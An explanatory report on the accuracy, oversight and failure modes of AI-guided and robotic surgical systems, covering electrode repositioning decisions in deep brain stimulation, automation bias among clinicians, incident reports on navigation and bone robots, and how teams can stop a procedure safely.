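If the scan shows that a stimulating electrode is 2 mm too deep, the surgeon can pull it back along the same track. Correcting an electrode that is 2 mm too far to one side requires another pass through the brain, which may cause bleeding.

Estimates of that bleeding risk differ about tenfold. Cheyuo, Vetkas and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive characterization of intracranial hemorrhage in deep brain stimulation*, pooled 63 studies and found bleeding with 1.6% of electrodes, about half of it causing symptoms. Sajonz, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Cerebral Intraparenchymal Hemorrhage due to Implantation of Electrodes for Deep Brain Stimulation*, found bleeding with 2.6% of 839 electrodes implanted in Freiburg. Two patients had permanent movement problems and one died, so 0.36% of electrodes led to lasting harm or death. Tonge, Ackermans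 and colleagues (2015), in *A detailed analysis of intracerebral hemorrhages in DBS surgeries*, counted every insertion, including those of thin recording electrodes, and found a risk of 0.23% per insertion. Three of the four patients who bled recovered and one died, so about 0.06% of insertions led to lasting harm or death.

Let G be the amount by which a second pass lowers the chance of a poor treatment result, H the chance that the pass causes lasting harm, and w how many times worse that harm would be than a poor result. Moving the electrode is worthwhile if

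G > w × H.

If the patient considers lasting harm ten times as bad as a poor result, G must exceed 3.6 percentage points with the Freiburg figure and 0.6 points with Tonge and colleagues' figure. The table assumes that nine out of ten second passes land well and the rest bring no benefit. The benefit values are invented because nobody has measured the benefit.

| Drop in the chance of a poor result if the second pass lands well | G | Decision with Freiburg's risk | Decision with Tonge and colleagues' risk |
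|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.9 points | Leave | Move |
| 3 points | 2.7 points | Leave | Move |
| 5 points | 4.5 points | Move | Move |

A patient who fears a bleed more would require a higher G. If the patient considers lasting harm 50 times as bad, G must exceed 18 points at Freiburg's risk and about 3 points at the lower risk.

The benefit of repositioning an electrode at 2 mm is hard to estimate because the evidence changes at about that distance. The pooled analysis found no loss up to 1.86 mm, while *Lead shift error and pneumocephalus* warns of poor results beyond 2 mm. The only direct comparison of repositioned and untouched electrodes here doesn't settle the matter. Ziechmann and colleagues found that movement symptoms improved by 38% in patients with repositioned electrodes and by 40% in the others, but only six of the 20 patients had repositioned electrodes. By the researchers'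 own calculation, each group needed at least 23 patients. The study also can't show how those six would have done if the surgeons had left their electrodes alone.

Because so little is known about the average patient, the direction of the error should matter a lot in deciding whether to move the electrode. An electrode 2 mm closer to the internal capsule than planned may cause speech or movement problems whenever clinicians turn up the current, which is a good reason to move it. Mostofi and colleagues think patients often tolerate an error backwards and towards the midline, because it puts the electrode farther from the capsule's fibres and closer to another region where stimulation can help.

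The patient's bleeding risk matters too. In 14 of the 17 Freiburg operations with bleeding, the patient was over 60 and the surgeons had used both sharp test electrodes and a particular type of permanent electrode. In *Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease*, Rasiah, Maheshwary and colleagues (2023) pooled 262 articles and found that bleeding increased with each additional test-electrode track. A replacement pass may carry a similar extra risk, so the average figure for a first pass could understate it.

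A correction of 2 mm is also close to the smallest a surgeon can make reliably. *Multiple Microelectrode Recordings in STN‐DBS Surgery for Parkinson's Disease* advises keeping tracks at least 2 mm apart, since a new electrode may otherwise slip into the old track. Ziechmann and colleagues usually drill a new hole and approach along a slightly different line.

The surgeon can also leave the electrode in place, test the stimulation and operate again only if the stimulation works badly. Most patients would avoid the extra pass, but those who need it would face a second operation, with another anaesthetic and risk of infection. On the present evidence, leaving the electrode seems the better choice for an older patient whose electrode is 2 mm off in a harmless direction. For a younger patient with an electrode near the internal capsule, it is better to move it while the patient is still asleep.

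### A confirmation image that doesn't rely on the guidance system

This reasoning holds only if the 2 mm figure is correct. If the software positions the confirmation image using the original registration, any error in that registration will carry over. If the new image shows the instrument but not the target, the team should register it to the plan again.

MRI can show both the electrode and the surrounding brain structures. CT shows the metal well but the target poorly, so software has to align the CT scan with the MRI scan from before the operation. *Awake versus Asleep Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery* notes that errors in this alignment can remain. Because the alignment is new, it can still reveal a reference frame that slipped during surgery, but not a distortion in the original MRI scan or a target that someone marked in the wrong place on it.

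*A General Framework for Characterizing Inaccuracy in Stereotactic Systems* (2025) groups the sources of error into imaging, registration, mechanical accuracy, target planning and path planning. Comparing a new image with the plan mainly tests registration and mechanical accuracy. To test the choice of target, someone has to look at the anatomy around the tip and judge whether the electrode is in a useful place.

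Even independent scans don't align perfectly. Mostofi and colleagues cite an alignment error between CT and MRI of less than 0.5 mm in each direction. If it were 0.5 mm in all three, the total would be √(3 × 0.5²), or about 0.9 mm. An electrode that measures 1.6 mm off, just over a 1.5 mm threshold, could then really be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.5 mm off. Before making another pass on such a reading, the team should repeat the alignment and have a second person mark the electrode. For their first 20 patients, Mostofi and colleagues had two surgeons mark the points together and found very little difference between the two surgeons. Scanner strength seems to matter less. *Comparison of Deep Brain Stimulation Lead Targeting Accuracy and Procedure Duration* (Southwell, Narvid and colleagues, 2016) found no significant difference in radial error between two MRI scanners, one with twice the magnetic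 field of the other, although it compared only 49 electrodes.

The measured position also depends on when the scan is taken. Air can enter the skull during surgery and let the brain shift, and the brain moves back as the body absorbs the air. For this reason, *Deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* measured the final position on a CT scan 30 days after surgery. That scan is probably the better measure of where the electrode will stay, but only a scan during the operation lets the surgeon correct a miss at once.

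Teams also measure error from different points. Ziechmann and colleagues used the centre of the deepest contact, Mostofi and colleagues used the part of the electrode closest to the target, and in *A Preliminary Study on the Accuracy of MRI-Guided Thalamic Infusion of AAV2-GFP* the operator marked the tip. A hospital that reports an average error of 0.9 mm may therefore be no more accurate than one that reports 1.4 mm.

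### What the record should hold

Mostofi and colleagues used two stereotactic frames of the same model, which they describe as identical. Across all 171 electrodes, the error was about 0.4 mm larger with one frame than with the other. No surgeon could have noticed this in a single patient, because errors varied by more than that between electrodes. The team found the difference only because they knew which frame the surgeon had used each time. Their senior surgeon has since switched to a newer frame that is maintained more often.

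A robot needs at least as full a record, since both the machine and the clinician can change the result.

| Item | What to write down | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Scan date, target, path, acceptance threshold and who approved them | Whether the target or the placement was at fault |
| Equipment and settings | Serial number, software version and everything that staff typed in | A faulty device or a wrong entry |
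| Suggestions | Each proposed movement and its predicted result | Whether the system's advice was right |
| Overrides | What the clinician changed or refused, and why | How often people corrected the system, or made things worse |
| Errors | The measured error before and after each correction | How much of the accuracy came from the robot |
| Final image | Scanner, time, method of alignment and who marked the tip | Whether someone else gets the same measurement |
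| Acceptance | Name, time and the reason for accepting an error above the threshold | Who decided, and on what grounds |

Typed entries belong in the record because a wrong one can injure a patient, just as a bad path can. In Bonnet and colleagues' study, someone entered the wrong needle length, and the needle punctured the lining around the lung. Suggestions that the clinician refused are just as important to record. If only accepted movements are recorded, a system that often gives bad advice will look reliable as long as clinicians keep catching its mistakes.

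Courts may also ask for this record after an injury, so the name on it should belong to the person who looked at the final image and made the decision, not to whoever logged in to the software. The entry can be short, with the surgeon's name underneath: "Right electrode 1.7 mm too far back on CT at 11:40, above our 1.5 mm limit. Clear of the internal capsule; patient is 74. Left in place."

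## Whether clinicians notice a wrong suggestion

An approval step protects the patient only if clinicians refuse bad suggestions more often than good ones. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong, makes this less likely. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition that covers two mistakes. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In surgery, approving a movement towards a blood vessel would be a commission error, and missing the vessel because the software has not marked it would be an omission error.

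### What 19 surgeons did with wrong advice

Morais, Filicori and colleagues tested surgeons directly in an experiment that appeared in the journal *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons, gives the main results. Nineteen surgeons judged overlays on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Each overlay suggested where to cut, and the researchers had made some of them wrong on purpose. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their judgements were right, which implies the following totals:

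| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overlay | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong overlay | 43 | 28 | 71 |

Someone who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons. The surgeons' review also reduced the share of wrong overlays only a little, from 31% of those they saw to 26% of those they accepted.

Psychologists measure how well people tell two things apart with an index called d′ ("d prime"). Here it is

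d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47,

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If surgeons accepted wrong overlays as often as correct ones, d′ would be 0. If they accepted 93% of the correct ones and 7% of the wrong ones, it would be about 3. With so few judgements the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8, so the surgeons probably did notice something, but not much.

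The experiment had no patient and no working AI. The surgeons could not move the camera, pull on the tissue or watch the footage just before the frame, which might have helped. They also had no bleeding or waiting team to distract them. Nearly a third of the overlays were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and people may watch less closely when errors are rare. The result also depends on how plausible the researchers made the wrong overlays, since a line straight through an artery is easier to reject than one a few millimetres off.

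Automation bias can't explain all 43 acceptances either, since some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong line without any overlay. The approval step fails to protect the patient in both cases, but the remedy differs. Surgeons who can't tell a good line from a bad one need training in anatomy more than a warning about automation bias.

### From one suggestion to a whole procedure

Suppose that 5% of a system's suggestions are wrong. This figure is only an illustration, and a real system could do much better or worse. If clinicians accept 60.6% of wrong suggestions, as in the experiment, the share of steps that go wrong unnoticed is

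0.05 × 0.606 = 0.030,

or about 3%. In a procedure with five such steps, each judged alone, the chance of at least one unnoticed error is

1 − (1 − 0.030)⁵ = 0.14,

or about 14%. Without any approval step it would be 23%.

With a measurement after each step, the team can also catch errors that the clinician did not notice in advance. If the measurement reveals a share m of the wrong movements that the clinician approved, the share of steps with an unnoticed wrong movement falls from 0.030 to 0.030 × (1 − m).

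| What happens after each approved movement | Steps with an unnoticed error | Five-step procedures with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 3.0% | 14% |
| A measurement reveals half of the errors | 1.5% | 7% |
| A measurement reveals nine in ten | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| In 5% of procedures, one registration error makes all five suggestions wrong, and the measurement relies on the same registration | 3.0% | 5%, with three wrong steps each on average |

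In the last row, fewer procedures go wrong, but in those that do, errors recur and the measurement does not detect them, as with the 3 mm registration error described earlier. Measuring after a step also cannot prevent that step from piercing a vessel.

The same rates can help decide when a new scan should replace the clinician's judgement. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a clinician who accepts them all makes 50 wrong movements. A clinician who judges suggestions as accurately as the surgeons did, and orders a scan whenever one looks wrong, makes 30 wrong movements and orders 239 scans, most of them for correct suggestions. A team that scans before every movement orders 1,000 scans and makes no wrong movements if the scans are reliable.

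When the surgeon judges by eye whether to scan, it therefore takes about 12 scans to prevent one wrong movement. Scanning every time prevents more wrong movements, but each additional one takes about 25 more scans. Piercing an artery in the brain is much worse than taking 25 extra image slices, but leaving a biopsy needle 1 mm off centre in a large lesion is not. When the possible harm is serious and a scan adds little burden, the team should scan routinely rather than wait until the surgeon has a doubt.

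### How wrong advice misleads radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect among radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings and deciding what to do next. They believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

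| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got fewer than half of the images right when the advice was wrong. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings made without AI. If the 12 images were unusually hard, part of the drop would have happened anyway, although a fall of 60 percentage points is difficult to explain that way.

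Experience protected readers better in a test with brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers received AI findings that included false alarms about aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 readings with AI and 30 without, so the result shows that experts can resist wrong advice but doesn't establish that they usually do.

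Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. A surgeon using guidance software that marks blood vessels could make the same omission error by assuming that an unmarked area is safe.

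Rates are much lower when researchers count only people who gave up a correct answer because of the advice. In Aubreville's *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. Wrong advice led them to change a correct judgement in 7% of consultations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the surgeons' 60.6%, which is a share of the wrong suggestions only and includes people who might have made the same error without the advice.

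The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. People may defer to advice in general more than to machines in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert.

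### Why steering a tool is different

A radiologist reads a fixed image that contains most of the evidence, and may learn only weeks later whether the reading was right. A surgeon in a correction loop can compare each movement's predicted result with the next scan, which takes much less judgement than deciding whether a shadow is cancer. The mammography figures may therefore be too pessimistic for procedures with a good measurement after every movement.

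Steering is harder in other ways. The surgeon has less time, the tissue moves, and a wrong action can harm the patient before anyone else checks it. Few people can tell by eye whether a knob needs one turn or one and a half.

The quality of the software's advice also depends on who holds the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients using ultrasound software that assessed lumps in the thyroid gland. The software was right in 40% to 100% of cases, depending on who held the probe. The operators' own accuracy in recommending biopsies barely changed, from 69.8% before they received its advice to 69.2% after. A hospital that tests guidance software only on well-chosen images will therefore learn little about the suggestions its own staff will see.

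*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* came closer to surgery by showing surgeons video of real injuries, with or without an AI overlay. In one video, surgeons with a certificate of skill in keyhole surgery recognized the injury 70.4% of the time with the overlay and 84.6% without it, while surgeons without the certificate did better with the overlay. The difference among certified surgeons was not statistically significant, and the study's suggestion that overlays may distract experts is speculative. The overlays did not increase false alarms.

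None of these experiments tested clinicians with wrong suggestions while they steered a needle by hand. Until one does, perhaps in artificial tissue, any estimate of how often clinicians catch bad steering advice will be a guess based on related tasks.

### Refusing good advice

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. In Morais and colleagues' experiment, 37 of the surgeons' 65 refusals were of correct overlays. If 5% of a system's suggestions were wrong and surgeons refused correct and wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, about 11 of every 12 refusals would be mistaken. Clinicians who notice this may stop refusing suggestions and trust the system too much.

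Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts, but they didn't test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap between how well software performs alone and how much it helps physicians may have grown.

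Clinicians can make fewer errors with AI even if they sometimes follow its wrong suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for knee ligament injuries in 200 cases. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, which is 9.2 fewer errors per 100 judgements. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 per 100 judgements. Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-tested system without good reason may act as irresponsibly as one who follows it uncritically.

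Refusing a suggestion is least disruptive while the instrument is still outside the body, so teams that want clinicians to refuse more readily should ask for their approval before the instrument is inserted.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Clinicians who decide before they see the advice have something to compare it with. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often a good initial decision became a bad final one. It is less certain whether deciding first prevents errors. The pathologists in Aubreville's study also gave an independent estimate, but wrong advice still overturned some correct estimates, and the study had no comparison group that skipped this step.

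*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) offers indirect support. In five experiments, researchers gave 3,132 people who were not clinicians hard questions on which they had made sure the AI was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but almost nobody did when AI advice was available, even if it appeared on the screen unasked. People with AI advice were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped only partly.

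If merely seeing an answer has this effect, software should hide its suggestion until the surgeon has committed to a rough estimate of the movement, such as "about 2 mm to the left". An approval screen could also offer "not sure, scan again" beside "accept" and "refuse". Both ideas are simple to implement but still need testing in surgery, and the surgeon can make an estimate only if the display shows enough information.

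Showing uncertainty is a popular proposal, but support for it is mixed. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, which his experiment did not test. The experiment did include a heatmap, a coloured layer that supposedly marked what the AI had found, but radiologists still followed wrong advice. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit from showing how the software reached its result, but it tested only four radiologists. Sánchez warns that explanations produced after the fact can increase trust without helping anyone tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

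Withholding doubtful advice may work better than adding information to it. Wang and colleagues estimated that suppressing the outputs most likely to mislead could cut automation bias by 41.7%, though they calculated this figure and did not test it in a trial. A warning of uncertainty is also more informative when it is based on two measurements that disagree, as when ClearPoint warns that its two predicted paths differ, than when a program rates its own confidence.

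Planted errors would let a hospital measure how often its clinicians catch wrong suggestions. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, want simulated operations to include incorrect prompts, corrupted data and disagreement between the software and what the surgeon finds. There seems to be no published evidence that such practice makes surgeons better at catching real errors. Assessing one person also takes many planted errors. If a surgeon catches four out of ten, the surgeon's true detection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Planted errors are better suited to a simulator, because using one in a real operation would require a foolproof way to stop the robot's movement.

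A second reader helps if they judge independently. If two people each accept 60.6% of wrong suggestions and either can refuse, both will accept only 37%, and the illustrative risk over five steps falls from 14% to 9%. But together they will also refuse 41% of correct suggestions, up from 23%. The benefit shrinks if both look at the same display and are misled by the same thing. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists double-read mammograms and discuss them, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. That design tests how AI affects double reading, not whether a second reader catches errors that the first one accepted. A colleague who checks the scan without seeing the suggestion would probably be more useful than one who watches the surgeon accept it.

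There seems to be no direct evidence on forced pauses either. In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A pause might therefore reduce the size of these errors but not their number. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review, concludes that people become less complacent when they put more effort into verification. This suggests using the pause for a specific check, such as touching a landmark, because waiting alone gives the clinician no new information.

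Teaching clinicians about AI is not enough to protect them from wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial can't measure whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

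The most promising change may be to give clinicians advice they can check quickly. Sánchez observes that AI has helped most where it points to a spot the clinician can inspect, and proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that this is because such advice is easy to check. In a trial of 685 patients, physicians found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software flagged possible growths during colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), compared with 40.4% without the software.

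In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose where to cut during robotic stomach surgery, with or without software that recognized the anatomy. Three experts rated the cutting lines, and the odds of an unsafe line were a quarter as high with the software. The software helped the surgeons see the anatomy, but they still had to work out the line themselves, whereas Morais and colleagues' surgeons only had to agree or disagree with one. The comparison is imperfect because the stomach study did not set out to test how surgeons respond to deliberately wrong output. Still, it is a good reason for guidance software to show the vessels along a proposed path as well as the path itself.

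### Keeping the skill to disagree

Clinicians can recognize a wrong suggestion only if they know roughly what a right one looks like, and they may lose that knowledge if software always supplies the answer. The best evidence is a study, described by Sánchez, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish endoscopy centres. Nineteen experienced physicians performed these colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it for routine use and others in the three months after.

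Physicians working without the software found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 patients before it was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, but the two groups of patients may have differed, and three months is too short to tell whether the drop lasts. Physicians may also have grown used to the software's help and looked less carefully when it was off, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill.

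No comparable study of surgeons exists. Velicki and colleagues consider loss of manual skill in heart surgery plausible but not established, and Leivaditis and colleagues treat it as a research priority. Velicki and colleagues recommend testing whether trainees can still perform when the guidance is removed. After 50 guided procedures, a trainee may have learned the anatomy or only how to follow arrows, and the guided results will look the same either way.

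There are good reasons to train surgeons without the system, but there seems to be no trial showing how much of this training they need or whether it makes them better at rejecting wrong advice. For a needle robot, trainees could practise on artificial tissue. They would plan a path, estimate each correction from the scan and only then compare their estimate with the software's suggestion. Hospitals could repeat the exercise every year with experienced surgeons, who are most likely to be alone with the system when it is wrong.

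## Failures during procedures and how to stop safely

Surgeons who treat chronic sinusitis work close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Many use a navigation system that shows where their instruments are on a scan of the patient's head. *Skull-Base Surgery*, a review of such systems, warns that an error of millimetres here can lead to catastrophic bleeding.

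### The reports about TruDi

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi sinus navigation system in 2021, about three years after the system went on the market. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The surgeon still moves the instrument by hand.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted eight reports to the FDA about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose,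 and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after a major artery was damaged, and both have sued.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. The company said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

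Integra is right that a report doesn't prove a cause, but a recall provides firmer evidence of one fault. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), one version of the software displayed the tip of a particular curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent warned that this could lead to a fluid leak, impaired vision or damage to the skull base. It told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a new version of the software. The recall covered 141 units.

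The FDA attributes the fault to a change in the software's design and doesn't mention machine learning. The recall confirms that TruDi could display a false position, but it doesn't establish that AI was responsible or that this fault caused any of the reported injuries.

### Why more reports need not mean more failures

Eight reports in about three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. Whether TruDi became more dangerous also depends on how many operations surgeons performed with it, which Reuters does not give. As a hypothetical example, suppose they performed 2,000 a year before the change and 18,000 a year afterwards. The rate would then have stayed at about 1.4 reports per 1,000 operations. If use had only doubled to 4,000 a year, the rate would have risen almost fivefold.

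The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using such reports to calculate rates, follow changes over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, and some incidents are reported more than once. Some reports contain mistakes, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. Publicity can also raise the count, since staff who have heard about a problem are more likely to report it. In its recall letter, Acclarent asked customers to report any trouble with the curette. The true increase could therefore be smaller or larger than the increase in reports.

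The number of reports doesn't always rise and fall with use. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, found 26 reports about joint-replacement robots and navigation systems in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Robotic operations on bones and joints increased by a third between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 financial years, so the fall in reports doesn't reflect a fall in use. Seven of the 2025 reports arrived on one day and concerned the same software fault.

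The TruDi reports also do not show that surgeons would do better without navigation. A pooled analysis cited in *Skull-Base Surgery* found that the odds of a major complication in sinus surgery were about a third as high with image guidance as without it. That result covers navigation in general, so TruDi could still be worse than its competitors.

### What goes wrong with robots that work on bone

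Incident reports are more useful for learning how a machine can fail, which doesn't require a count of operations. Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, sorted reports to the FDA about robots that guide screws into the spine. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, did the same for robotic arms that help surgeons hollow out the hip socket and fit an artificial cup during hip replacement.

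| Study | Period | Total | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, spine | 2017–2021 | 265 events | 163 misplaced screws; 58 cases of imprecision noticed before a screw went in; 23 mechanical failures; 18 software failures |
| Graefe and colleagues, hip | 2017–2021 | 546 events | 304 hardware failures; 63 inaccurately placed cups; 52 software failures; 52 complications after the operation, such as fractures and loosening |

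More than half of the reports of misplaced screws (93 of 163) involved more than one screw. A registration error would produce this pattern because it shifts every path in the plan, but the reports don't establish the cause. In 25 cases the patient had to return to the operating room, and 14 patients suffered nerve damage. Teams noticed the problem in time in 58 cases, so checking before insertion can work, but these reports can't be used to measure how often it does because a hospital has less reason to report an error that harmed nobody.

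In the hip reports, broken hardware was the most common problem, but surgeons switched to working by hand after only 4 of the 304 hardware failures, compared with 32 of the 52 software failures. Staff can often replace a broken handle, but the robot is of little use if it can't locate the bone.

### Signs that the guidance is wrong

Graefe and colleagues found 12 reports of unexpected robot movement and five of a black or frozen display. Unexpected movement and a black screen are obvious, but a frozen image is harder to notice because it looks the same as a correct display of an instrument at rest. The clinician can check for this by drawing the instrument back slightly and seeing whether the position on the screen follows. A displayed position that jumps while the hand is still suggests that a tracking marker has moved or the camera has lost sight of it.

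Disagreement between the screen and what the clinician can see or feel is another warning. If the camera in the nose shows an instrument against bone while the navigation screen shows it in open space, the surgeon should stop relying on the navigation. In one Australian case, the team had planned to remove 9.5 mm of bone. The system's own check during the operation raised no concern, but a hand measurement of the cut gave 13 mm.

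The fault that led to TruDi's recall affected a particular curette, so checking a landmark with a different instrument might not have revealed it. Surgeons should repeat the check whenever they switch to an instrument whose position the software calculates separately.

In a correction loop, an error that doesn't shrink as predicted is a sign of a fault. If half of a large error remains after two corrections, the team has good reason to look for a fault before approving a third.

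Unexpected force can mean that the instrument has met bone or a vessel wall, or that it has bent. A sudden loss of resistance can be just as serious. Rowe and Rowe found nine reports of cuts beyond the planned limits with the MAKO robot, an arm that is supposed to keep the surgeon from making such cuts. In the example they give, the cuts were 1.5 to 3 mm too deep even though the boundary was switched on. The surgeon may feel nothing wrong in such a case, because the arm resists only where the computer places the boundary.

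Sometimes a system fails without warning. In eight of 15 reports about an older navigation system from Zimmer, the result differed from what the screen had shown, and no error message appeared. In 11 reports about the NAVIO and Cori knee robots, the software didn't warn surgeons, as it should have, that the planned cut might notch the front of the thigh bone, which can lead to a fracture. In one case the surgeon made the cut and then smoothed the bone by hand. Clinicians therefore can't treat the absence of an alarm as confirmation that the plan is safe.

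### From holding still to continuing by hand

The first response to most of these signs is to hold still. The clinician stops advancing the instrument, rejects any pending suggestion and switches off whatever cuts or burns. Stopping the robot may not switch off the cutting or burning tool. In *ARTS* (2026), a research platform for keyhole surgery, the stop button halts all three arms, but the generator that heats the cutting instruments has its own power switch. If the arm stops while the current is on, the instrument can keep burning the same spot. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), where an experimental robot removes part of a kidney, an assistant holds the cutting tool's power cable, ready to unplug it.

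Holding still is usually safe in bone, but an instrument in the liver or lung may need to be released quickly. If an organ moves 10 mm with each breath and the patient takes 12 breaths a minute, the organ will pull against a needle held by a locked arm 12 times a minute and may tear. The anaesthetist can pause the ventilator briefly, and the clinician can free a light needle from the gripper so that it moves with the organ. A heavy instrument needs support first, or its weight may drag the tip sideways. If the instrument has jaws, they have to release the tissue before anyone pulls the instrument out.

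Next, the clinician may need to withdraw the instrument along the same path, pulling it straight back without tilting it. If the robot has lost track of its position, withdrawing by hand is generally safer, because the motors would follow a route calculated from the wrong starting point. The robot has to allow manual withdrawal. *State of the Art and Future Opportunities in MRI-Guided Robot-Assisted Surgery* describes a design in which the arm locks in place after a fault but the clinician can still slide the instrument out.

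Withdrawal is not always the right next step. A needle that has pierced an artery may be partly plugging the hole, so removing it could make the bleeding worse. If the patient is stable and the team suspects this injury, it is better to scan and prepare to treat the bleeding before moving anything.

In other cases, the team can re-image once the instrument is clear. The new scan should show any damage as well as the target, without relying on the suspect registration. Restarting the software may clear a frozen screen, but it won't correct a slipped reference frame.

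Finally, the team decides whether to continue by hand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, distinguishes removing the immediate danger from restoring the conditions needed to finish the task. Withdrawing the needle, for example, may remove the danger but leave the registration unusable. Continuing by hand makes sense only if the surgeon can reach the target without the robot, has done so recently and has the instruments in the room. Otherwise the team should postpone the procedure if the patient can wait.

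Graefe and colleagues found that surgeons abandoned the robot in 71 of 521 hip reports (14%). The delays mentioned in the reports averaged 17.9 minutes and ranged from one minute to an hour. Abandoning the robot was about half as common in older reports on surgical robots of all kinds. According to the review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, 7.3% of 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 involved a change to a non-robotic technique and 3.1% involved a system restart.

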